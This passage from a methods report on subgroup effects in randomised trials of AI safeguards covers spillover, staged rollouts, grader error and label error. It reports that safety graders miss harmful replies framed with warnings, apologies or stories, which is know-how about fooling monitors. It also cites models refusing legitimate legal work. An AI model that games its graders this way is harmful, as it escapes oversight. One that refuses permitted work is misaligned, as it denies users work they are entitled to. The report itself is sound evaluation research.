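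The stricter threshold makes the trial more likely to miss a real difference. In the 40-organisation trial, the smallest reliably detectable difference between novices and experts would rise from about 5.4 to 7.3 percentage points. A provider would need about 70% more organisations to restore the lost power. This matters most when the missed effect is a harm. If the alert made experts accept four percentage points more faulty outputs, the trial would have about a 53% chance of detecting this at a threshold of 0.05 but only 19% at 0.005.

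The threshold for protecting people can differ from the threshold for publishing a claim. If leaving a harmful alert on is 20 times as bad as switching off a harmless one, the provider should switch the alert off for experts whenever the probability that it harms them exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. Evidence far too weak to publish could justify that. The guidelines are compatible with this approach because they call for reporting all harms by group, not only the significant ones, though they set no separate threshold for acting on them.

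The provider could therefore require p < 0.005 before announcing that the alert works better for novices, and apply the test for tolerable harm to each group without correcting for the number of groups. If the alert had no effect on any of ten groups, flagging harm at a one-sided 5% level would raise at least one false alarm in up to 40% of trials. For each false alarm, the provider would have to review that group's incident logs, or turn the alert off for a few weeks while it collected more data.

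## Spillover, staged rollouts and changing safeguards

The methods so far assume that only the safeguard arm receives the second-check alert and that the alert stays the same throughout the trial. In a real AI rollout, people in the control arm pick up the habits the alert encourages from contacts elsewhere, and the provider may change the product partway through. These problems often affect one subgroup more than another, which can make a differential effect appear where there is none or reverse a real one.

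### Spillover

Suppose the alert has a true effect of −1 point among both novices and experts. If novices in control organisations pick up 40% of the benefit and experts there pick up none, the trial will show an effect of −0.6 for novices and −1 for experts, giving a δ of +0.4 instead of zero. In general, if controls in a subgroup receive a share s of the effect, the trial measures (1 − s) times the true effect in that subgroup. With the made-up effects of −10 and −4 points, the same spillover would shrink the novices' effect from −10 to −6 and δ from −6 to −2. If the novices' share were 60%, δ would be zero.

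This kind of spillover can only shrink the average effect, but it can raise or lower δ, depending on which subgroup's controls benefit more. Randomising whole organisations prevents most spillover between colleagues, but a contractor may still work for clients in both arms, and novices may copy a checking routine from an online forum.

Spillover can also leave controls worse off. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) note that a medical tool may encourage doctors to use scarce resources, such as intensive-care beds, that other doctors' patients also need. The alert could have a similar effect if it sent doubtful outputs to human reviewers who also served the control organisations. Reviews there would slow down and more faulty outputs would go undetected, so the alert would seem more effective than it is, especially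 in the subgroup that relies most on the reviewers.

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested several ways to limit the problem, including monitoring the control group's use of AI, blocking websites, and offering an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to breaking the rules. Researchers can then exclude the rule-breakers, but this is risky in a subgroup analysis. If the control experts who found their own checking tool were also the most careful, removing them would leave less careful experts in the control group and exaggerate the alert's effect on experts. It is safer to keep everybody in the main analysis and use the admissions to estimate s for each subgroup.

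Spillover between colleagues in a safeguard organisation does not bias the trial, because it would also happen after a full rollout, but it affects what δ implies for a partial rollout. Suppose three of the experts' four points of protection come from their own alerts and the fourth from cleaner documents that novices pass to them. If the provider switched the alert off for experts only, they would lose three points instead of four. A provider considering this could test a novices-only alert in a third group of organisations, if the product allows different settings for different users.

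### The effect of assignment and the effect of use

Many users will not do what the alert asks. Some will dismiss it unread, and others will move to a personal chatbot account that has no alert. The effect of assignment is the difference switching on the alert makes across a whole subgroup, including people who ignore it. The effect of use is the difference the alert makes to people who act on it.

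Suppose acting on the alert reduces bad acceptances by eight points for both novices and experts, but 75% of novices act on it and only 50% of experts do. The effects of assignment are then −6 and −4 points, so δ is −2 for assignment and zero for use. The effect of assignment is still the right one for a rollout decision, but the effect of use matters more for a redesign, because it would show that the alert works for experts who heed it.

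Uptake in the control arm can also reduce the effect of assignment. If a fifth of control experts installed an equally good checker of their own, the difference in uptake between the arms would fall from 50 to 30 percentage points, and the effect among experts would shrink from −4 to −2.4.

To estimate the effect of use, the analyst divides the effect of assignment by the difference in uptake. In the original example, this gives −6/0.75 = −8 for novices and −4/0.5 = −8 for experts. The method is valid only if the alert has no effect on people who don't act on it. It would fail, for example, if the alert annoyed experts who ignored it and made them careless elsewhere. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the experts' standard error. People who heed alerts may differ from the rest of their subgroup, so the result may not apply to all novices or all experts.

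Wang and Baiocchi apply the same idea to single decisions. They call a decision "yielding" if the person would go against the tool's recommendation without seeing it but follows it when shown. If the recommendations are right for 80% of yielding yes/no decisions, following them corrects 80% of these decisions and makes the other 20% wrong, a net gain of 60 percentage points. If the recommendations were equally accurate on both groups' yielding decisions, δ would depend entirely on how often each group yields. If novices yielded on 10% of decisions and experts on 5%, the alert would improve novices' accuracy by six percentage points and experts' by three. The provider can estimate these rates by running the tool in the control arm and recording its recommendations without showing them to participants.

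A provider that sees only its own logs can also misjudge an alert's effect if users move work to unsanctioned tools. Suppose the alert reduces experts' bad acceptances from 18% to 14% on the official tool, but experts respond by moving a fifth of their work to an unsanctioned chatbot, where the rate is still 18%. Their overall rate is then 14.8%, so the true effect is −3.2 points, but the logs show −4. If novices stay on the official tool, the logs understate the size of δ.

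### Users in several teams

The three-level model assumes that each user belongs to one team, but an expert may advise several. A multiple-membership model replaces the single team effect uₜ with a weighted sum:

Σₜ wᵢₜuₜ

Here wᵢₜ is the share of user i's working time spent in team t, and each user's shares add up to 1. If the variance of uₜ is 20, a user who splits their time equally between two teams has a team variance of (0.25 + 0.25) × 20 = 10. Two users' outcomes are correlated to the extent that they spend time in the same teams. Assigning each user to a single main team would treat the teams as more separate than they are.

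Shared users cause a larger problem when the provider randomises teams. Suppose every expert spends 70% of their time in a main team and 30% in another, and the two teams are in independently chosen arms. Experts whose main team has the alert will on average have it for 85% of their time, compared with 15% for other experts, a difference of 70 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to exposure, the estimate for experts will be −2.8 points instead of −4. The estimate for novices who work in only one team will still be −10, so δ will appear as −7.2 instead of −6.

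Randomising organisations avoids this by putting all of a user's teams in the same arm. A t-test on the organisations' gaps is then valid however much the teams overlap. The analyst still needs a multiple-membership model to compare technical with client-facing teams. For a user who spends 70% of their time in technical teams, the analyst can set L to 0.7.

Some contractors work for several client organisations, so the provider can treat organisations that share many staff as one cluster. If eight of the 40 organisations formed four linked pairs, there would be 36 clusters and the standard errors would rise by about 5%.

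### Why a parallel trial hides variation between organisations

The alert may help a lot in one organisation and not at all in another. The 40-organisation trial can hardly detect such variation because it is a parallel trial, meaning that each organisation stays in one arm throughout. Let vⱼ be the difference between the alert's effect in organisation j and its average effect. The average outcome is β₀ + uⱼ in an organisation without the alert and β₀ + β₁ + uⱼ + vⱼ in one with it, plus chance error from individual users in both cases. If an organisation with the alert has an unusually low rate of bad acceptances, the alert may work well there or the staff may always have been careful, and the trial has no data from that organisation without the alert to separate the two.

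The only clue to how much the alert's effect varies across organisations is the spread of their averages in each arm. The variance of these averages is σᵤ² without the alert and σᵤ² + σᵥ² + 2σᵤᵥ with it, where σᵤᵥ is the covariance between an organisation's usual level and the alert's effect there. If careless organisations benefit more, the covariance is negative and can cancel the extra variation. For example, with σᵤ² = 40, σᵥ² = 20 and σᵤᵥ = −10, both arms have a variance of 40, even though the alert's effect has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across organisations. Even without this cancellation, with 20 organisations per arm, one arm's variance would have to be about 2.5 times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant.

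The same is true of δ. A parallel trial can show that the alert narrows the gap between novices and experts by six points on average, but not whether the gap narrows by six points in every organisation or by 12 points in half of them and not at all in the rest.

Observing an organisation with and without the alert gives an estimate of the effect in that organisation. Hemming, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Extending the I-squared statistic to describe treatment effect heterogeneity*, use this approach in a trial that encouraged women in Guatemala to give birth in hospital. Each of the 33 clusters started without the programme and switched to it at a random time. The average effect was almost zero (−0.02 hospital births a month, 95% confidence interval −1.8 to 1.8), but the estimated effects ranged from about eight fewer births a month in one cluster to nearly four more in another. For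 a new cluster, the 95% prediction interval ran from −8.2 to 8.1. Reporting only the average would have suggested that the programme made no difference anywhere.

The model may have overestimated the variation because it assumed that all clusters shared the same time trend. If a local hospital had closed a ward during the trial, the fall in births would have looked like a harmful effect of the programme in that cluster. The same method found little variation in a trial of two drugs for preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, where the prediction interval for a new hospital was only −0.03 to 0.04 on a logarithmic scale.

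### Staged rollouts

The Guatemalan trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all clusters start without the treatment and switch to it in a random order until all have it. A five-month version for the 40 organisations might look like this.

| Organisations | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Off | On | On | On | On |
| 11–20 | Off | Off | On | On | On |
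| 21–30 | Off | Off | Off | On | On |
| 31–40 | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |

A practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased product rollouts an underused opportunity for research, since companies often cannot give a new technology to everyone at once. The provider should still randomise the order in which clients receive it, because starting with the most eager clients would make the early group differ from the late one. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* accepts the stepped wedge design when a phased rollout is inevitable, but argues that there is no ethical justification for delaying a treatment that researchers already believe works just to measure its effect.

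The months with the alert come later, on average, than the months without it, so the main statistical danger is mistaking a change over time for an effect of the alert. Hemming, Taljaard and Forbes (2017), in *Analysis of cluster randomised stepped wedge trials with repeated cross-sectional samples*, give an example. Ten teams of midwives were trained, in a random order, to encourage membrane sweeping, a procedure that reduces the need to induce labour. The share of women who had the procedure was 44.3% before the training and 46.4% after, an odds ratio of 1.11. But it was already becoming more common in teams that had not yet been trained. Adjusting for time changed the odds ratio to 0.78, which suggests that the training reduced its use, although neither result was statistically significant.

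A model for the staged rollout therefore needs a separate effect πₖ for each month k:

Y = β₀ + πₖ + (ξ + vⱼ)X + uⱼ + e

X changes from 0 to 1 when organisation j gets the alert, ξ is the alert's average effect, and vⱼ is a random treatment effect that lets the alert's effect vary between organisations. The model should also allow uⱼ and vⱼ to be correlated.

To compare novices with experts, the analyst adds τL and δLX as before, along with separate month effects for novices. Suppose novices improve by one point a month through practice alone and experts do not improve. In the schedule above, observations with the alert come two months later, on average, than those without it. A model with the same time trend for both groups would therefore overestimate the alert's extra benefit to novices by about two points, because it would include their gains from practice. A parallel trial avoids this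 error because both arms run at the same time.

A staged rollout can compare sectors far more precisely. In the earlier example, the comparison between regulated and unregulated organisations had a standard error of 4.4 points, mostly because organisations have different usual levels. In a staged rollout, each organisation serves as its own control, so these differences largely cancel. If an organisation's average varied from month to month with a standard deviation of two points, apart from any effect of the safety measure, the standard error would fall to about 1.0.

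If the alert's effect had a standard deviation of four points across organisations, the standard error would be at least 1.6. A model without vⱼ would still give a standard error of about 1.0, and so too many false positives. Comparing novices with experts requires a similar random effect for how much the alert changes the gap between them in each organisation. With that effect included, the staged design also lowers the floor on the smallest detectable difference between the two groups, because each organisation's usual gap is present both with and without the alert.

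### When the effect changes with use

The calculation of 1.0 assumes that the alert works equally well in its first month and its fourth. Liu and colleagues' subgroup method also assumes a constant effect. But users may learn to use an alert well or grow tired of it. Of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 examined changes with repeated exposure, and only 11 assigned groups of decision-makers at random.

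In a stepped-wedge trial, this can cause a severe error. Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of stepped wedge cluster randomized trials*, prove that a model with one constant effect estimates a weighted sum of the effects at each exposure time (the time since a cluster switched), in which some weights can be negative. For the 40-organisation schedule, their formula gives weights of about 1.0, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for the first to fourth months of use. Some weights are negative because the organisations that switch early become a comparison group for those that switch late. If the alert is still becoming more effective in the early group, the model counts part of that improvement as a general time trend.

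If novices learn to use the alert while experts increasingly ignore it, fitting the constant-effect model to each group would give roughly these results.

| Effect in points | Month 1 of use | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | True average | Constant-effect estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 | −10 | −2 |
| Experts | −7 | −5 | −3 | −1 | −4 | −8 |
| δ | +3 | −3 | −9 | −15 | −6 | +6 |

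The alert helps novices six points more than experts on average, but the model's estimate of this difference has the opposite sign. Recruiting more organisations would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

Kenny and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each exposure time and then averaging them. To compare subgroups, the analyst does this within each one. In their simulations of 24 clusters, the method removed the bias but made the estimates somewhat less precise. In the staged comparison of sectors, it would raise the standard error from 1.0 to about 1.7 points. The effect in the fourth month of use is especially uncertain because only the first ten organisations reach that month. The provider can improve this estimate by continuing to collect data after every organisation has switched.

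Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's effect at a given time into the immediate effect, which is what happens when somebody first uses it, and the habituation effect, which is the further change that comes from having used it before. In the table, the experts' immediate effect is −7 points, and habituation has added +6 by the fourth month. For novices, the figures are −4 and −12. The alert worked well for experts until they stopped paying attention to it, but a provider that saw only the fourth month might conclude that it never suited them. In such cases, Wang and Baiocchi suggest refresher training, or showing advice only where it is most useful. If a tool is harmful at first and helpful later, they suggest practice sessions before people use it on real decisions.

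They also define a skilling effect, which compares people who have just lost a tool with people who never had it. This would show whether novices had learned to spot faulty outputs themselves or had come to depend on the alert. They propose a "stepped double wedge" design to estimate it, in which some participants always have the tool, some never do, some gain it at different times, and some start with it and lose it at different times.

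With five periods, the design requires ten schedules, or four organisations per schedule in the 40-organisation trial. The estimate of the habituation effect in the last period would then depend on comparing four organisations with four others. Wang and Baiocchi designed it for individual decision-makers and left a clustered version to future work. A simpler plan for 40 organisations would divide the trial into two halves and use three groups: one with the alert throughout, one without it, and one that gets it at the halfway point. In the second half, comparing the late group with the group without the alert gives the immediate effect, and comparing the two groups with the alert gives the habituation effect. This plan does not estimate the skilling effect.

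Randomising single outputs, as 52 of the 274 trials did with single decisions, does not solve the problem. Users would see the alert only half the time and never become as habituated as they would after a full rollout. Suppose, in Wang and Baiocchi's model of growing over-reliance, that the advice is right 80% of the time and constant exposure eventually makes novices 20 percentage points more likely to follow it. A long trial that showed advice on half of the decisions would understate the novices' gain in accuracy by 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2, or six percentage points. If experts did not develop the habit, the estimate of δ would be wrong by the same amount.

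### Updates during the trial

An AI product can also change on a particular date, however long each organisation has been using it. Lee, Turner and Kenny (2024), in *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary*, call this second scale calendar time. They found that a constant-effect model was fairly robust when effects varied by calendar time. But a model that allowed effects to vary by exposure time when they varied by calendar time, or the reverse, could give an average effect with the wrong sign. They did not cover effects that vary on both scales, which may well occur in an AI rollout as users adapt and the provider releases new versions.

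A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that their team had planned a study around a publicly available model that could run code. The model then began refusing many more requests, and the team lost access to the earlier version. If an update reaches both arms of a trial together, the comparison remains fair, but the trial estimates the effect of a changing system. If it reaches some users earlier than others, the analyst may confuse differences between versions with differences between people. For example, regulated organisations may delay updates until their compliance staff approve them, so a difference between sectors could come entirely from the regulated organisations using an older version of the alert.

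The simplest remedy is to freeze the versions. The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study and to label every configuration. A provider that tests its own alert can arrange this more easily than an outside researcher, but it should not withhold an urgent security fix for a trial. Freezing suits short trials best, because after a long freeze the result may describe a product that nobody uses any more.

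If an update is unavoidable, the analyst can add version-by-treatment terms. Let V be 0 before the update and 1 after it. The model then gains V and LV, which capture changes that affect both arms, along with

κVX + ηLVX

Here κ is the change in the alert's effect on experts, and η is the change in the differential effect, which is δ before the update and δ + η after it. The 40-organisation trial would probably not detect a change in δ caused by an update halfway through. The standard error of η could be as high as 2.5 points if each organisation's usual gap stayed the same, so the update would have to change δ by about seven points for the trial to detect it reliably.

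In a parallel trial, η also includes habituation, because every organisation with the alert has used it for the same length of time when the update arrives. Staggered starts help to separate habituation from the effect of the update, provided that some organisations are still without the alert after the update. In the five-month schedule, an update at the start of month 5 would be too late, because every organisation would have the alert by then and the analyst could not tell a better alert from a general improvement. *Time-varying treatment effect models in stepped-wedge cluster-randomized trials with multiple interventions* (2025) covers trials that introduce several treatments in sequence, which is one way to model successive versions of the alert. This paper, too, leaves models in which effects vary by both calendar and exposure time to future work, along with sample-size formulas.

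The provider can instead define the treatment as a policy of updates, such as "the second-check alert, with whatever improvements the provider releases over six months". The estimand is then the effect of following that policy, and δ is the difference in that effect between novices and experts. This policy is closer to what clients buy, but the result gives little information about any single version and may not hold if the provider later updates the alert much faster or in a different way.

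The provider should write down the policy's rules for updates before the trial. Updates to the underlying AI model should reach both arms on the same day, and updates to the alert should reach all safeguard organisations together. The rules should also state what may prompt a change. If the provider sees in the trial data that experts are ignoring the alert and redesigns it for them, the improvement is part of the policy only if the provider would also monitor and redesign the alert this way after the rollout.

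## Measuring safety outcomes and group membership

The second-check alert may seem to help experts less than novices only because the provider detects experts' mistakes less reliably. Or it may seem to help both groups almost equally because the provider has labelled many novices as experts. Recruiting more organisations does not correct either error.

### Where the outcomes come from

The provider can count incident reports, ask experts to review the work, survey users, or have a language model grade the transcripts. Incident reports concern real harm, but somebody has to notice the problem first. An alert that teaches novices to recognise faulty outputs could therefore raise the number of reports while lowering the number of faults. Expert review, which doctors carried out in a trial in Kenyan clinics, is more accurate but too slow for millions of outputs. Surveys cover things that aren't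 logged, such as whether somebody acted on advice, but people forget and some don't answer.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) combined several of these sources in a trial of 2,302 people who talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They surveyed participants before and after the conversation and again two to three weeks later. A model trained on professionals' ratings blocked potentially harmful replies during the chats. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and estimated that 0.09% of all replies were potentially harmful.

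In validation, this grader was 96% accurate at telling safe advice from harmful advice, but that is less reassuring when harm is rare. If 0.09% of replies were harmful, a grader that wrongly flagged 4% of safe replies would raise about 44 false alarms for every harmful reply. Reviewing the flagged replies removes the false alarms but can't find the harmful replies the grader missed.

### How grading errors create differential effects

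A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its specificity (Sp) is the share of harmless cases that it passes. If the true rate of harm is p, then

observed rate = Se × p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1)p

If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, the false alarms in the first term cancel when the analyst subtracts one arm from the other. The observed risk difference is therefore Se + Sp − 1 times the true one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, calls this factor J.

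With a specificity of 0.99, a true fall of 1 point in harm appears as a fall of 0.89 points if the sensitivity is 0.9, and 0.59 points if it is 0.6. If the sensitivity were 0.9 for novices and 0.6 for experts, an alert that reduced harm by 1 point in both groups would appear to reduce it by 0.3 points more for novices. Unequal sensitivity can also hide a real difference. With the made-up effects of −10 points for novices and −4 points for experts, a sensitivity of 0.6 for novices and 0.9 for experts would shrink δ from −6 to −2.3.

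A grader can create a false difference between groups on the ratio scale even if it is equally accurate for everybody. In the earlier example, a safeguard halved the risk in both groups, from 4% to 2% among novices and from 1% to 0.5% among experts. If the grader had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, the observed risk ratios would be 0.61 for novices and 0.76 for experts. The experts' ratio is further from the true value of 0.5 because false alarms make up more of their observed rate, and the safeguard doesn't reduce false alarms.

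### Safeguards that change what the grader reads

A safeguard might make the AI open risky answers with a warning but change nothing else, so that 10% of replies to novices and 2% of replies to experts are harmful in both arms. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies in both arms, and its sensitivity is 0.9 without the warnings and 0.7 with them, the observed rate of harm falls from 9.9% to 7.9% among novices and from 2.8% to 2.4% among experts. The safeguard appears to reduce harm in both groups, by 1.6 percentage points more among novices, although the true rates are the same in both arms.

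A reply's wording can mislead model graders about its safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a joint exercise by government AI safety institutes, compared a model grader with human annotators. They disagreed most often over replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the grader often accepted. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) isolated the effect of wording by adding an apology to one of two identical replies and asking 11 models, all now old, which reply was safer. Nine favoured the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that rewriting replies as stories raised one safety grader's miss rate by 24 percentage points.

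High overall accuracy does little to prevent biased effect estimates. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug trial with a true effect of 1.0 on the log-odds scale. A grader that was 85% accurate and erred at random gave an estimate of 0.62. Two graders that were about 94% accurate, but missed more cases in one arm than the other, gave estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

Yang and Wang also used eight models to re-grade pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme in 30 American schools. The effect size was 0.44 with the original human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. The model whose scores agreed best with the human ones did not give the closest estimate of the effect. A provider choosing a grader therefore needs to know how its errors are distributed between the trial arms, as well as how closely it agrees with people.

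### Validation samples and corrected estimates

To measure these errors, the provider can have people label a random sample of outputs from each combination of arm and subgroup. The labellers should not know the arm, the subgroup or the grader's verdict. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, a 2026 paper on safety training, two authors labelled 200 responses without knowing which training method had produced each one. The grader missed 13 of 112 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged one of 88 safe ones, which gives a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.99.

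Graders can also err by flagging safe responses as unsafe. In the human audit for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), the main grader wrongly flagged six responses as unsafe and missed only one unsafe response. The audit sampled 185 responses, five or six from each of 36 combinations of model and configuration. This sample covers every combination but is far too small to estimate an error rate for each.

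Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct the observed rate by solving the formula above for p:

corrected rate = (observed rate + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The analyst applies this separately in each arm and subgroup and then calculates δ as usual. Because the validation sample gives only estimates of Se and Sp, the correction adds variance. If the sample contains m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless cases, the added variance for one group is

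[(1 − p)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

Uncertainty about the grader can be the largest source of error in the trial. In the alert example, the made-up rates are 30%, 20%, 18% and 14%. If the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and people check 200 outputs in each of the four groups, uncertainty about the grader alone gives δ a standard error of 2.6 points. The trial's own standard error was 1.9 points when the gap between novices and experts varied across organisations, so the total rises to 3.2 points. Reducing the grader's contribution to 1 point would require checking about 5,300 outputs in total instead of 800.

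Using only the human labels for the same 800 outputs would be less precise here, with a standard error of at least 5.6 points. But Lee and colleagues show that human labels alone are more precise when the grader is poor or the outcome is rare. By their formula, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95 improves on human labels alone only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%, and many serious harms are rarer than that.

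An alternative called PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels in the validation sample and adds a multiple of the difference between the grader's average over all outputs and its average in that sample. If the grader is uninformative, the multiple shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human average. PPI++ requires a validation sample that represents the group in question, whereas the other correction can use a sample with a different rate of harm, provided that Se and Sp are the same in the sample and the group.

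Using one validation sample for both arms saves money but can badly distort the comparison between them. Fiedler gives an example with two language models that answered biology questions. The first was 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader's J was only 0.09 for its answers, against 0.38 for the second model's. The raw grades put the first model 12.7 points behind, and a correction based on a shared validation sample widened the gap to 33 points. PPI++ with separate samples correctly put the first model ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points. No correction works well when J is near zero, so the provider should then find a better grader or make a weaker claim.

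These formulas treat the labelled outputs as independent. In a cluster trial, the provider should draw these outputs from many organisations and calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole organisations, repeating the correction for each resample.

### Do graders err more for some users?

There is good evidence that graders' accuracy varies by language. Vij and colleagues found that the grader disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Each language had few annotators, so some of the variation may reflect how strict those annotators were.

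*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) gave a grader the same replies twice, in the original language and in English translation. The grader labelled more of the Igbo and Swahili replies "harmful" in translation. The grader probably missed harm in the originals, though translation can also distort a reply.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The first two columns of figures below are its results for Qwen3Guard, an eight-billion-parameter safety model. The last column gives J, calculated from the formula.

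| Language | Implicit hate missed | Harmless look-alikes flagged | A true fall of 10 points would appear as |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 6.5 points |
| French | 12.1% | 30.3% | 5.8 points |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 5.0 points |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 0.8 points |
| Hindi in Latin script | 77.1% | 19.9% | 0.3 points |

If a safeguard protected English and Arabic speakers equally, a trial that used this grader on such material would still find that it worked for English speakers and did almost nothing for Arabic speakers. The errors would be less severe in ordinary transcripts, because the harmless cases were chosen to resemble hate speech and the model was built to judge requests to an AI. The strongest current models may also do much better. But a larger model isn't necessarily fairer, since the eight-billion-parameter version was far better than the smaller version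 in nine languages but hardly better in Arabic or romanised Hindi.

Graders' consistency also depends on the topic. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six graders the same replies in six languages. Agreement across languages, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 for replies about violence and similar harms, but only from 0.09 to 0.58 for advice in regulated fields such as finance. One grader had no score for this advice because it called every reply safe. Grading could therefore be less consistent for regulated organisations than for unregulated ones, because their transcripts differ in topic.

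Evidence on dialect is older or less direct. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) shows that models answer questions in that dialect less accurately, so grading errors are plausible, but the paper does not measure them. There seems to be no comparable evidence on novices and experts. A grader may misread experts' jargon, or novices may give too little context for it to judge the answer.

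Few researchers check their graders in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers on multilingual grading, found that researchers tend to trust model graders too much and to rely on just one. A provider that checks its grader needs enough cases to tell real differences between languages from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a grader errs on 10% of cases in all of ten languages, and people check 100 cases in each, the measured error rates of the best and worst languages will differ by about nine percentage points by chance. Detecting one language with an error rate ten points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting a five-point difference takes about 800.

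### Needless refusals

A trial that counts only harm will favour a filter that refuses everything. The provider should therefore also measure the share of legitimate requests that the tool refuses. This share can be substantial in some occupations. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that models refused 6.4% of requests to translate criminal-court material and 7.2% of requests to summarise it.

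A filter could thus have a δ of zero for harm and a large δ for refusals. For example, it might prevent three harmful replies per 1,000 requests in every team, but refuse five legitimate requests per 1,000 in marketing and 70 in criminal law. The provider would then have good reason to set it differently for the lawyers. The refusal rate may understate how much legitimate work the filter prevents, because people stop asking for things that the tool has refused before.

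Refusals are easy to grade, and disclaimers are somewhat harder. In the court study, three model graders had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.98 on which replies were refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 on which contained disclaimers. Disclaimers are also a poor measure of safety. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) describes replies about eating disorders that begin by recommending a specialist and then give unsafe dietary advice.

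Users react differently to the same refusal. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to rate replies to requests that the researchers had given a harmless or malicious motive. The ratings depended mostly on whether the reply matched the person's expectations, and the motive had little effect. A fraud investigator who expects an answer may therefore resent a refusal that a novice would accept. Giving general information without actionable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

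Participants liked full answers best even when their assigned motive was malicious. Satisfaction scores can therefore help measure a safeguard's downsides for users, but they can't show whether it makes anybody safer.

### Inferred and missing group labels

The provider may not know who is a novice, and may have to infer it from usage logs or job titles. Some of the users it labels as novices will then be experts, and the reverse. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) explains why this shrinks the difference between groups: each labelled group is a mixture, and two mixtures differ less than two pure groups. If the errors are unrelated to how people respond to the alert,

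observed δ = (a + b − 1) × true δ

where a is the share of labelled novices who really are novices and b is the share of labelled experts who really are experts. If half of all users are novices and the label is right 85% of the time in both groups, the made-up δ of −6 shrinks to −4.2.

The loss is greater when one group is small. If only 10% of users were experts and the label were still right for 85% of each group, most of the people labelled as experts would be novices, and δ would shrink to −2.2. Labelling more users reduces the standard error but not the bias.

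Label errors can also exaggerate δ if they are related to the outcome. In the case with equal groups, suppose the 15% of novices labelled as experts are unusually careful people whom the alert does not help. The measured effect would then be −10.6 points among users labelled as novices and −3.4 among those labelled as experts, so δ would be −7.2 instead of −6. This could easily happen if the provider inferred experience from how well people used the tool. The provider could estimate the error rate by asking a random sample of users about their experience, and could check whether the errors are related to the outcome by comparing the wrongly labelled users with the rest.

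Some attributes, such as disability or first language, are too private to infer. If users disclose them voluntarily before randomisation, the comparison between the arms remains fair, but the result applies only to people who chose to disclose. A client may be willing to share only the proportion of novices in each team. This allows comparisons between teams and between organisations, but they can have a different sign from the comparison between colleagues. It would be better for the client to send only the average outcomes of its novices and of its experts. These two numbers are enough for a t-test on the organisations' gaps between novices and experts, so the client doesn't have to share individual labels.

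### Subgroups defined after assignment

Membership of some subgroups, such as heavy users or people who dismiss alerts, depends on what users do during the trial. The alert can change who belongs to such a group, so comparing the arms within it is not a randomised comparison.

Suppose an alert has no effect on any user's rate of bad acceptances. Half of all users are careful, with a rate of 10%, and half are careless, with a rate of 30%. Without the alert, half of each group are heavy users. The interruptions annoy careless users, and with the alert only a fifth of them use the tool heavily.

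| Group, by usage during the trial | Alert off | Alert on | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20.0% | 15.7% | −4.3 points |
| Light users | 20.0% | 22.3% | +2.3 points |

The alert only moved careless people from the heavy-use group to the light-use group, but it seems to protect heavy users and harm light ones, with a δ of −6.6 points. Adjusting for usage in a regression would cause a similar error.

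The alert can also change inferred labels. If the provider infers experience from transcripts written during the trial, novices who have learned from the alert to check their work may look like experts. The provider should infer every label from data collected before the draw, and treat people who join later as a separate group. To find out whether the alert suits heavy users, for example, the provider can group people by their usage in the three months before the trial.

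## Subgroup findings from randomised AI deployments

Few real trials resemble the one with 40 organisations, and the closest ones test different things. In some, the AI itself is the safeguard, because it checks people's work and warns them of errors. In others, researchers compare versions of an AI tool with and without protections. Many more give AI to one arm and not the other. Subgroup results from this last kind of trial show who benefits from AI, but different people may benefit from a safeguard.

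### An AI second check in Kenyan clinics

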